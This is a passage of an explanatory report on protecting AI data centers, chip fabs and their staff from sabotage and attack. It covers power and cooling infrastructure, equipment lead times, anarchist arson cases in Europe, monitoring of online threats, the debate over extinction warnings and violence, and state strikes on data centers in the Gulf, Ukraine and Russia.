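# Protecting AI data centers, chip factories and staff from physical attack and sabotage

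## What has to be protected and who might attack it

Physical security for AI infrastructure means protecting the buildings, machines and people behind artificial intelligence from deliberate harm. It covers data centers, which are buildings full of servers with their own power, cooling and network equipment; fabs, the factories that make computer chips; and the people who build, run and approve both. Data centers and fabs supply compute, which means both the chips and machines that train and run AI models and the capacity they provide. In this field, sabotage means damage or disruption meant to stop something working, and doesn't include theft or spying.

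For most of the industry's history, the public paid little attention to how these sites were guarded. "No one really worried about big boxes sitting in the middle of nowhere," Greg Parker of the consultancy FTI said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Concern became widespread in March 2026, when Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

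### From the grid to the chip

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a set of neighboring buildings that run specialized AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Several buildings on one site form a campus. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI follows have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice the peak demand of New York City. Computers account for 15.7 gigawatts of that, and cooling and other overhead account for the rest.

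A campus gets its electricity from the public grid, an on-site gas-fired plant, or both. According to *The Anatomy of AI Power*, the grid line arrives at 110 kilovolts or more, and transformers in an on-site substation step the voltage down to between 11 and 35 kilovolts. The current then passes through switchgear, which routes it and isolates faults. The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries and electronics that evens out the current and keeps the servers running between a power cut and the start of the backup generators. Those generators usually burn diesel. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) describes a building in Northern Virginia with almost 40 of them, which the operator runs only during outages and occasional tests.

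The building's halls contain rows of racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. A common Nvidia model holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, such a rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The racks are so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs. An engineer who showed the Axios reporter round a test hall valued one rack at about $1 million. A full one may well cost more, because 72 chips alone come to between $1.8 million and $2.9 million at the $25,000 to $40,000 per chip that Goldman and Rapp (2026) give in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center*.

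Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. In most new AI halls, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the hall. Chillers outside release it to the air by evaporating water in a cooling tower or blowing air over refrigerator coils. This equipment has to stand in the open and is large enough to show in satellite images, so an operator cannot expect to keep the existence of a big campus secret. Simpler control systems run the cooling, the fire suppression and the doors.

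The last element is the network. Fiber-optic cables inside the halls connect thousands of chips so that they work as a single computer. OpenAI says the fiber at its Abilene campus would circle the Earth 16 times. Other fiber lines connect the campus to its users and to other sites. Distance hardly matters to most users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. A distant data center with spare chips can therefore take over much of the work of a disabled one.

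### One campus in figures

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings on 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers). In its November 2026 estimate, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the computers' capacity at 824 megawatts and the capital cost of the whole campus at $31.2 billion. With cooling and other loads, the campus needs about 1,200 megawatts, more than Seattle uses on average. Its chips have roughly the computing power of a million Nvidia H100s, a GPU that analysts use as a standard unit. Two other American data centers have more power for their computers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 megawatts, and the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic has 1,037 megawatts and a cost of $39.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

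Most of that money pays for the computers in the halls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and labor. If Abilene follows the same pattern, its computers account for about $21 billion.

The companies that build an AI data center, own its chips and use them can all be different. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the infrastructure company Crusoe built the Abilene data center, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

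### How long replacement takes

An operator that keeps spares can swap a failed server, fan, pump or cable within days. Replacing large numbers of chips takes longer because buyers have to wait their turn, and some can't order them at all. After Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* judged that Russia would struggle to replace the American-designed Nvidia chips in them. Constructing a whole building takes more than a year. Epoch AI estimates that the first one at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation.

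The longest waits are for heavy electrical equipment. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) puts transformer lead times at up to two years, four times the wait before 2022. Other estimates are higher, partly because they cover larger units. Power Magazine cites a mid-2025 survey in which lead times for large power transformers averaged 128 weeks, although the supply of smaller distribution transformers had improved. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the very largest transformers and reports that some switchgear makers are almost sold out until 2029. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists one to three years for engine-driven generators and two to four for large gas turbines.

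Transformers are slow to replace because manufacturers usually build large ones to order, for a particular voltage, cooling system and set of local rules. *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that delivery needs special rail cars or trucks, and installation needs skilled crews and weeks of testing. The US government has long known of the problem. GAO, the congressional audit office, cites the Department of Energy's view that large transformers face physical threats and could take years to replace. The AI boom makes the wait longer. Johns Hopkins researchers Yao and Dvorkin expect an equipment shortage by 2030, and data centers account for as much as two-thirds of it, according to Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026). The article also reports that under high demand the United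 States could be short of nearly 15 percent of the transformers it needs.

These waiting times are for new orders. A damaged campus could recover sooner if its owner has a spare unit or can borrow one from a utility, because it would then wait only for transport, installation and testing. The price of equipment is a poor guide to how long an outage would last. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* puts power distribution and cooling at only about 15 percent of spending on data center equipment, yet they account for some of the longest delays.

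### Chip factories and people

A fab takes several months and hundreds of steps to make an advanced chip, in rooms with almost no dust or vibration. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips that AI data centers use. Losing a leading fab would therefore do wider harm than losing a data center, which hurts its owner and customers. The loss of the fab would delay every data center still waiting for chips, including any that needed them for repairs.

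The number of people to protect at a data center falls sharply once construction ends. About 3,000 workers were on the Abilene site in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes that it is hard to vet thousands of people from many different firms. Goldman and Rapp cite a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical operating data center, including technicians, facilities staff and guards. Many of the people at risk work elsewhere, including researchers and executives in city offices and the local officials who vote on permits.

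### Four kinds of harm

Most writing on AI security is about the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model. A thief does best by staying unnoticed. The owner still has the model after the theft and loses only exclusive possession of it, which can't be repaired.

Destruction is the permanent loss of buildings or equipment. An attacker can cause it without reaching a computer or knowing anything about the model, but gains nothing usable. The owner learns of the loss at once and can replace what was lost, given money and time. Protecting against destruction can make theft easier, since keeping copies of the weights at more sites also gives a thief more places to try.

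In an interruption, the equipment survives but stops working, for instance because the power has failed. The harm depends on what the chips were doing. If they were serving customers, the customers lose the service, and Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, told Bloomberg Government that banks, pipelines and hospitals could feel the effects. If they were training a model, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy from which work can resume. A short stop therefore loses the work since that checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Bloomberg Government's warning that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training looks too strong for a stop like this, though it may hold for one of several months.

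Injury covers physical harm to anyone on or near a site, and to staff and officials elsewhere. Encryption, a main safeguard for model weights, does not protect an electrician or a guard, and backups cannot undo an injury.

Intimidation is the use of violence or threats to change what people do, for example to make an engineer resign, a council refuse a permit or a company drop a project. It may involve no damage and can happen far from any data center. In 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center. The attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also happened far from any server. People who make threats need their targets to hear of them, unlike thieves of model weights, who benefit from secrecy.

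### Who might attack

Defenders can sort possible attackers into five kinds:

- A lone individual plans and acts without an organization, and so may leave police few messages to intercept.
- An organized cell is a small group that shares out the work and can keep up a campaign, sometimes from anti-technology extremism, which is support for violence against technology or its makers and does not include lawful criticism of AI or data centers.
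- A crowd becomes an attacker only when people in it go beyond lawful protest to break in, cause damage or assault someone.
- States, and the proxies they arm, pay or direct, can use weapons that no private guard force could stop.
- Insiders are all those with authorized access, contractors, cleaners and guards included, and the rare one who turns to sabotage has already passed the gate.

The kinds of attacker overlap, since a state can pay a local resident to start a fire and a cell can recruit a contractor. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half the respondents named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure.

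### From deterrence to recovery

Security planners divide the defense of a site into five steps: deter, detect, delay, respond and recover. Deterring an attacker means persuading them not to try. If that fails, the defender has to notice the attack, slow it down, bring in people who can stop it, and afterwards restore what it damaged.

The three middle steps work together only if the delay that remains after detection is longer than the response time. Suppose an alarm sounds when an intruder crosses the fence, the doors and walls beyond it hold the intruder up for nine minutes, and the police need twelve minutes to arrive. The police will be three minutes too late. An earlier alarm, stronger doors or a closer response force would each close the gap. A barrier that the intruder crosses before the alarm sounds doesn't help, because nobody is on the way yet.

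| Step | What it involves | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deter | Visible security, prosecution, the threat of retaliation | Operator or landlord; police and courts; against states, governments and their armed forces |
| Detect | Guards, cameras, alarms, warnings, air surveillance | Operator or landlord on site; utility at its own substations; police for threats from individuals and groups; armed forces for the airspace |
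| Delay | Fences, walls, doors, locks | Landlord for the perimeter and building; tenant for its own halls; utility for its own equipment |
| Respond | Confronting intruders, arrest, firefighting, air defense | Guards first, then police and fire services; armed forces against a military attack |
| Recover | Repair, replacement, moving work elsewhere | Operator or landlord for the building; owner of the chips for the servers; utility for the grid supply |

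Attacks from the air fit the scheme poorly. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the usual fences, access controls and cameras are meant to stop a person on the ground. They do not slow a drone. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data center can do a "minimal number of things" against a bomb from a fighter jet. Operators depend on their government to deter and intercept such attacks, and their own efforts can contribute most to recovery.

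Where the operator, landlord and tenant are separate companies, their contracts determine who pays for each security measure. Large technology companies generally set the physical security requirements for their own sites, and as of April 2026 the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting rules specific to data centers. The FBI had increased its contact with owners and operators. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps companies protect critical infrastructure, had planned to study how a data center failure could spread to sectors such as health care, but a partial government shutdown halted the work.

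## Attacks by extremist cells and lone individuals

Outside war zones, small anarchist groups in Europe have caused most of the known damage to AI sites and technology companies, mainly by setting fire to power cables and building sites. In *War Against Technology*, a survey of these attacks for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Lubrano (2026) finds no coordinated international campaign. Most attackers act alone or in separate cells, but they increasingly choose similar targets.

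### The record from 2024 to 2026

The table covers the main attacks by small groups on AI sites, technology companies and their power supply. The motives come from the attackers' statements, where they made any.

| Date | Target | Attackers and motive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Tesla's car factory in Grünheide, near Berlin | Vulkangruppe; anarchists see Tesla as a symbol of surveillance and environmental harm | Several days' production; several hundred million euros by Tesla's estimate |
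| September 2025 | Power supply of the Adlershof technology park, Berlin | Anarchists, according to Lubrano; technology companies' part in policing and control | Tens of thousands of households without power for days; tens of millions of euros |
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI campus at Equinix's data center in Meudon, France | Anarchist cell; Equinix's alleged part in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza | No known figure |
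| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Vulkangruppe; fossil fuels and the electricity demand of AI data centers | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power |
| April 2026 | Building site of a technology center at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa | Anarchist cell; ties between technology, research and war | No known figure |
| September 2026 | Offices of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal | About ten people; no known statement, but graffiti against data centers | Broken windows and graffiti |
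| October 2026 | Power cables of a business park in Marzahn, Berlin | Kinder des Zorns; products with military uses | 19 businesses temporarily off the grid |

The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") is an anarchist network that has been active since 2011. Lubrano attributes to it at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure, including railways and power lines. In its statement on the January 2026 attack, the network said it was protecting the Earth and its inhabitants from the fossil fuel industry and AI. Most of those who lost power were residents, and *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that 100,000 of them went without electricity or heating for days in midwinter. Large data centers have batteries and generators for power failures, so an attack on the public grid is likely to harm their neighbors more than the data centers themselves.

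Police have been slow to find the people responsible. In mid-July, federal police had still not made a breakthrough after checking hundreds of tips about the January attack (Koch-Klaucke, *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*, 2026). Four days later, Mandurino reported that investigators had apparently identified suspects in Berlin's power attacks. A year after the Adlershof fire, police and prosecutors were still investigating four suspects (dpa-AFX, *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof*, 2026). Long investigations weaken deterrence because attackers who see no arrests have less reason to expect to be caught.

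Meudon is the only case in the table where the target was a data center, and the attackers hit a part still under construction. A fire at a building site can delay a project and add to its cost, but it usually doesn't interrupt service. The Pisa site was also unfinished. Around the same time, another anarchist cell sabotaged electrical facilities that supply arms factories near Bourges in central France. The statements on both attacks condemned the use of technology and research for war.

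Late on 15 September, about ten people smashed several windows and sprayed graffiti at the offices of Mila, a Montreal AI institute, according to police cited in The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). The attack came hours before an AI conference that Mila had helped organize. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that vandals also damaged a nearby building of another AI company, and that one slogan read "burn the data centers." Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. The reported damage amounts to vandalism, and the word "ransack" overstates it by suggesting that people got inside and wrecked the rooms.

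The fire in Marzahn on 5 October is the most recent attack in the table. Steinmüller (2026), in *„Kinder des Zorns“ bekennt sich zu Brandstiftung in Marzahn*, reports that emergency generators were powering the affected businesses by nine that morning. A group calling itself Kinder des Zorns ("children of wrath") claimed the attack the same day. It named three technology companies as its real targets because their products have both civilian and military uses, and did not give AI as a reason.

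Lone individuals appear less often. In April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," whose bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1996. The suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. The shooting at the home of the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson and the firebombing of Altman's house both happened within a week of that arrest.

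The length of the list depends on which attacks count as anti-technology. Lubrano also counts the railway sabotage during the 2024 Paris Olympics, which disrupted the journeys of about 800,000 people, and a 2025 arson attack that cut power to about 160,000 homes during the Cannes film festival. Technology was only part of the stated motive in both cases. Some attacks on the German grid have no known link to AI, such as the substation fire that caused a large power cut in the southwestern city of Reutlingen, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Anschläge auf die Stromversorgung in Deutschland* (2026) reported in June.

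Open protest belongs in a separate list, even if some protesters break the law. On 6 November 2026, several hundred activists occupied the site of a planned Microsoft data center in Amsterdam, according to AFP's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). They were answering a public call for two days of protest across Europe. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* adds that police seized break-in tools and suspected stolen goods. A crowd that gathers in daylight after a public call presents a different problem from a cell that comes at night and hides its members' names.

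### Why AI attracts this anger

The attackers give very different reasons, from the war in Gaza to the electricity that data centers use. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, sorts the beliefs behind anti-technology extremism by the kind of security that technology seems to threaten:

- **Material** grievances are about livelihoods and living conditions, such as a lost job, a higher electricity bill or wealth that goes to a few owners.
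- **Ontological** grievances are about what it means to be a person. Many extremists see technology as a single "mega-machine" that reduces people to cogs and takes away their freedom to direct their own lives.
- **Existential** grievances are about survival, whether of humanity or of the natural world.

One statement can express several of these grievances. The Vulkangruppe's stated aim of protecting the Earth is existential, while its complaint about AI's electricity use could also be material. Lubrano thinks AI has become a main target partly because it provokes all three kinds of grievance and partly because of what it symbolizes. People who regard technology as one connected system currently see AI as its most visible part.

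The typology also helps explain how attackers choose their targets. Lubrano describes two tracks of violence. People who attack infrastructure hope to disable something the technological system needs, and some of them believe that enough damage could bring down the whole system. People who attack executives or researchers want to set an example and inspire imitators, an idea anarchists call propaganda of the deed. An attack on infrastructure can therefore succeed unnoticed if it disables the equipment, but an attack on a person needs publicity to achieve most of its purpose.

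A second explanation, from the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, starts from what he calls the accountability gap (summarized in The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate*, 2026). Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide on benefits and the system wrongly refuses someone's claim. The developer has never heard of the claimant, the agency only bought a product, and the official on the telephone only passes on the result. The claimant has suffered a real harm but can't find anyone who decided to cause it. On this account, the anger moves to people and places that stand for AI and are easy to find, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a data center. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* makes the same point about buildings, which give a physical location to a system that is otherwise hard to locate.

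Veilleux-Lepage also expects target substitution, in which attackers turn to easier targets when their first choice is better protected. He argues that as companies protect their executives, anger may shift to local officials who have no guards. The Soufan Center believes this is already happening, because much of the most threatening language it finds online concerns local decisions on data centers. The two April attacks are weak evidence of this shift. The shots at Gibson's home came four days before the attack on Altman's, so whoever fired them can't have been reacting to the extra protection that executives received after that attack.

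The accountability gap is a theoretical framework. Veilleux-Lepage does not test it on a dataset or try to predict how often violence will happen. The framework also fits some cases better than others. A resident who blames a data center for noise or high bills knows which company built it and which councillors approved it, so the gap is not needed to explain anger at a councillor. No attacker in the table is known to have suffered from a decision made by an AI system. The framework may matter more if AI takes over more decisions about jobs, credit and welfare.

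### A year of online threats

Because attacks are rare, researchers also study what people write before and after them. The Soufan Center, a security research organization in New York, followed online discussion of data centers from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit. Its staff collected posts expressing both ordinary opposition and threats, using an automated keyword search and manual searches.

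The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) describes a high volume of posts throughout, with a surge that began in April 2026 and a higher baseline afterwards. News stories caused most of the peaks, including reports in late May that a Meta data center had polluted drinking water in Georgia. By then, each new story was drawing far more reposts and comments than similar ones had earlier in the year. Most critics wrote about water or electricity and the grid.

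Threats made up a small fraction of the posts the Soufan Center collected, but the exact share is unknown because the center gives no total. Its researchers found hundreds of threatening posts, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence, and these came in short bursts. The largest group of direct threats was against infrastructure. Only a small minority were against council members, planning commissioners or the companies involved.

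A keyword search can also miss the memes, emoji and deliberate misspellings that some users adopt to get past moderators, and public posts don't include threats made by phone, by letter or at the door. In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a disputed data center was being built, resigned and cited death threats. Officials may therefore face more danger than their small share of the online threats suggests.

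The number of threats in a country is also a poor guide to the number of attacks there. Most of the disputes the Soufan Center describes are American, yet most of the sabotage in the table happened in Germany, France and Italy, where cells tend to publish a statement after an attack and may say little beforehand. The Soufan Center also judges that stories about undrinkable water or lost homes have the greatest potential to radicalize people. That is plausible, since such stories spread widely, but the monitoring covered only posts and did not track whether the people who wrote them became violent.

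### Extinction warnings and violence

Some AI researchers and campaigners warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. The attack on Altman's home raised serious questions about whether such warnings help cause violence. According to the Soufan Center, the suspect's online writings moved from interest in AI safety to fear of extinction, and finally to praise for martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development until companies can show that it is safe, and often posted on its Discord server. Police found a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and investors.

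The argument for a causal link does not require anyone to have called for violence. It runs as follows:

1. A listener comes to believe that a few companies are likely to kill everyone, including the listener's own family.
2. Most people accept that force can be justified to save innocent lives, and here the number of lives is as large as it can be.
3. The listener also believes that there is little time left and that governments will not act, so lawful protest looks hopeless.
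4. The companies and their leaders are well known, and the listener concludes that attacking them is a kind of self-defense.

Lubrano's work gives this some support. He finds that many anti-technology movements expect an apocalypse, and he argues that the resulting urgency pushes them to escalate. This applies to fears for the natural world as much as to fears about AI.

The pause group and many other organizations that worry about AI reject the final step, and they distanced themselves from the attack and from violence as a form of protest. Their position is consistent with their warnings, because someone can accept the first three steps and still conclude that violence would make the outcome worse. Several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI, and the death of one executive would not stop them. An attack could also make it harder for these organizations to win over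 the public and lawmakers, on whom any pause would depend.

Another reply is that silence could also be dangerous. Lubrano lists existential risk from AI among the genuine concerns of lawful and nonviolent groups, and warns that ignoring or repressing such concerns could increase extremism. On this view, an organization that offers petitions, meetings and marches gives frightened people something lawful to do. It is hard to know how often this prevents an attack, because there is no record of attacks that did not happen.

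The cases settle very little of this. Of the incidents described above, only the attack on Altman's home has a reported link to fears of extinction from AI. The Vulkangruppe wrote about energy and the Earth, the Meudon cell about surveillance and Gaza, and the note left at Gibson's home was about data centers. Wilkins introduces the Montreal vandalism by describing growing anxiety about an "AI doomsday," but the one slogan he quotes does not mention extinction. Even the Altman suspect had at least one other influence, a killing over health insurance that had nothing to do with AI. Months before the attack, he had spoken of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

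A single case also cannot show that warnings about extinction from AI raise the risk of violence. Researchers would need to compare how often people who fear extinction from AI turn violent with how often otherwise similar people without that fear do, and they know neither rate. If both rates were one in a million, the fear would add nothing to the total amount of violence, even though every attacker in the first group would mention it. The Altman case is better evidence for the narrower claim that fear of extinction can influence whom a violent person attacks and how he justifies it. This is reason enough for AI companies to take the possibility seriously when they protect their leaders, and for campaigners to say plainly that they oppose violence, but it does not justify treating everyone who gives such warnings as a suspect.

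### How to read the record

No comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists. Lubrano notes that existing collections file many of them under broader labels such as left-wing, anarchist or environmentalist, and that some attacks go unnoticed. Even Kaczynski is often listed as an environmentalist. So nobody can say with confidence how fast such attacks are increasing, and some of the apparent rise in 2026 may come from journalists paying more attention after April. Europol reports that left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 percent of completed, foiled and failed terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025, but these shares cover every left-wing cause and leave out anti-technology attacks by the far right.

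A useful database would allow more than one motive for each attack or plot. In June 2026 the authorities stopped a plot to kill senior officials at a sports event at the White House, and the Soufan Center reports that the water use of data centers was one of several grievances behind it. A database that allowed only one motive would have to either attribute the plot to data centers alone or leave them out. A useful database would also record foiled plots separately from completed attacks, because the number of foiled plots depends partly on how hard the police are looking.

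Copycat attacks make it even harder to identify a trend. In spring 2025 anarchist blogs called for attacks on Tesla, and arsonists and vandals then hit its dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Dresden. If these are counted as independent events, hostility appears to rise suddenly, although much of the rise came from one appeal. Attacks close together in time may also be unrelated. Those in Indianapolis, Pisa, Bourges and San Francisco all took place within about five days in April 2026, but there is no public evidence that any of them inspired another. Security managers should increase protection for a few weeks after a widely reported attack or a public call for attacks, without assuming that the higher risk is permanent.

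Claims of responsibility need checking as well. Anyone can publish an anonymous statement under a new name. Steinmüller notes that Kinder des Zorns had apparently never claimed an attack before, at least under that name. A group can take credit for someone else's fire, or for an accident, to look stronger than it is. A foreign intelligence service could carry out an attack and claim it in the name of local activists. A claim is more credible if it contains details that only the attackers could know, and most credible if a court later confirms it.

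Officials' early suspicions can be just as unreliable. When a series of attacks struck the German grid around the start of September 2026, senior security officials in two states said they could not rule out a foreign power's involvement. On 8 September police arrested a 48-year-old man who was carrying explosives, according to Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026) reports that he had claimed responsibility for the attacks. Federal prosecutors took over the case on 10 September and did not allege that a foreign power had directed the attacks, according to Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026).

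The last difficulty is telling threats from mere talk. Most of the violent language that the Soufan Center collected had a vague target, such as "a data center" or "everyone involved," and the researchers thought it more rhetorical than credible. They took a similar view of slang that uses Mangione's first name as a verb for killing. But the Altman suspect had used it, so analysts can't ignore such slang, even though it doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack. The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking for a specific target, scouting, the ability to attack, and steps toward an attack. A post saying that all data centers should burn meets none of these criteria. Someone who has photographed the gates of one site and asked when its guards change shifts meets at least the first two, even if he has never posted a threat.

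## Attacks by states and their proxies

Armed forces have done far more damage to data centers than any extremist cell. Russia aimed some of the first cruise missiles of its 2022 invasion at Ukrainian government data centers. Such attacks became a recognized part of warfare only in 2026, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of war. Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine have all struck data centers since then.

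### The Gulf

In early March 2026 Iran began to retaliate for a joint US-Israeli military campaign by attacking Gulf states that host American bases. Its drones hit two data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone struck close enough to an Amazon site in Bahrain to damage it. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the impacts damaged the structures and interrupted power, and that in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Such water can ruin servers that the explosion did not reach.

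*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive, with failures in everything from banking to consumer services. That early estimate of the damage proved too low. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones of one or more data centers, and it keeps the zones separate so that one failure does not stop them all. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole region went offline. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent sites or systems. In Bahrain the common cause was the war, since an attacker who can reach one zone in a small country can probably reach the rest.

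On 21 July Iran attacked an Amazon data center in Bahrain again, this time with missiles. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that satellite images showed extensive damage. It dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, although Amazon reported damage in Bahrain in March. The accounts are consistent if the April attack caused the second outage, but Amazon declined to comment.

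Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not restore some of its customers' data. In Bahrain, customers lost everything they had stored only in that region. In the UAE, they lost whatever they had stored only in one of the three availability zones, and engineers were still working on the other two. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many with the help of backups. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that Amazon gave no timeline for recovery. The company has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, almost a year after the first strikes.

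Data centers in Iran were also attacked. On 11 March a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the regular army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. According to CSIS, the strike disrupted military pay and knocked the bank's online services offline, at least temporarily. CSIS does not name the attacker, but Goldman reports that the United States attacked one Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes. This was probably the one.

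The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran planned to strike in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google, Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region.

### Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). An attack on a district of Kyiv on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers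 as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). The strikes left about 100,000 households without internet. They would have done more harm if Ukraine had not already stored critical data on servers in allied European countries.

Ukraine then hit a series of data centers in Russia. Most of the dates in the table below come from Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* reported the last strike listed.

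| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Site shut down |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir region | Site shut down |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo | AI center, reportedly still under construction; damage undisclosed |
| 18 October | Data center in St. Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte | Damage undisclosed |
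| By 25 October | Finance ministry, Gorodets | Damage to a site said to hold the national tax database |

Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike, which injured nobody. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connectivity on the company's network fell to around 70 percent of normal and Yandex moved the lost site's work to its other data centers. After the third strike, its cloud service went into emergency mode. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* explains that Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and shifting the load to the others, but had not prepared to lose two and part of a third within four days.

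Losing a second data center is much worse than losing the first. Suppose a company has six equal data centers and keeps one sixth of its total capacity free. If it loses one, the other five can carry all the work, with no capacity to spare. If it loses two, the remaining four can carry only four fifths of the work, and the company has to decide which customers lose service.

The outages spread well beyond Yandex because many other companies rented its servers. People across Russia could not call a taxi, order a delivery or open their email. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a user of the company's payment service: "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." Yandex replied that customers' funds were safe, but could not say when the service would work again. Some people with diabetes had trouble with online services that monitor their blood glucose.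 Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Users in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which have no part in the war, could not order taxis or food.

Most experts Fortune cites expect repairs to take months, if not years. Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three Russian competitors, including VK Cloud. A week later Ukraine hit the data center serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. Customers who had followed the advice still relied on data centers within range of the same drones, unless they had chosen servers abroad.

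The loss to Russian AI is harder to estimate. Yandex trains its models partly on three supercomputers, all in the data centers that Ukraine struck. Meduza wrote on 12 October that it was unclear what had happened to the supercomputers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, their hard-to-replace Nvidia chips are A100s, a model from 2020.

Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian campaigner for internet freedom, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have almost no effect on the worldwide race, since a Kremlin-aligned university had already estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China. Both can be right, because a loss can be serious for Russia and small by world standards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the Kaluga campus at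 63 megawatts, about 5 percent of what OpenAI's campus in Abilene needs.

### How many attacks

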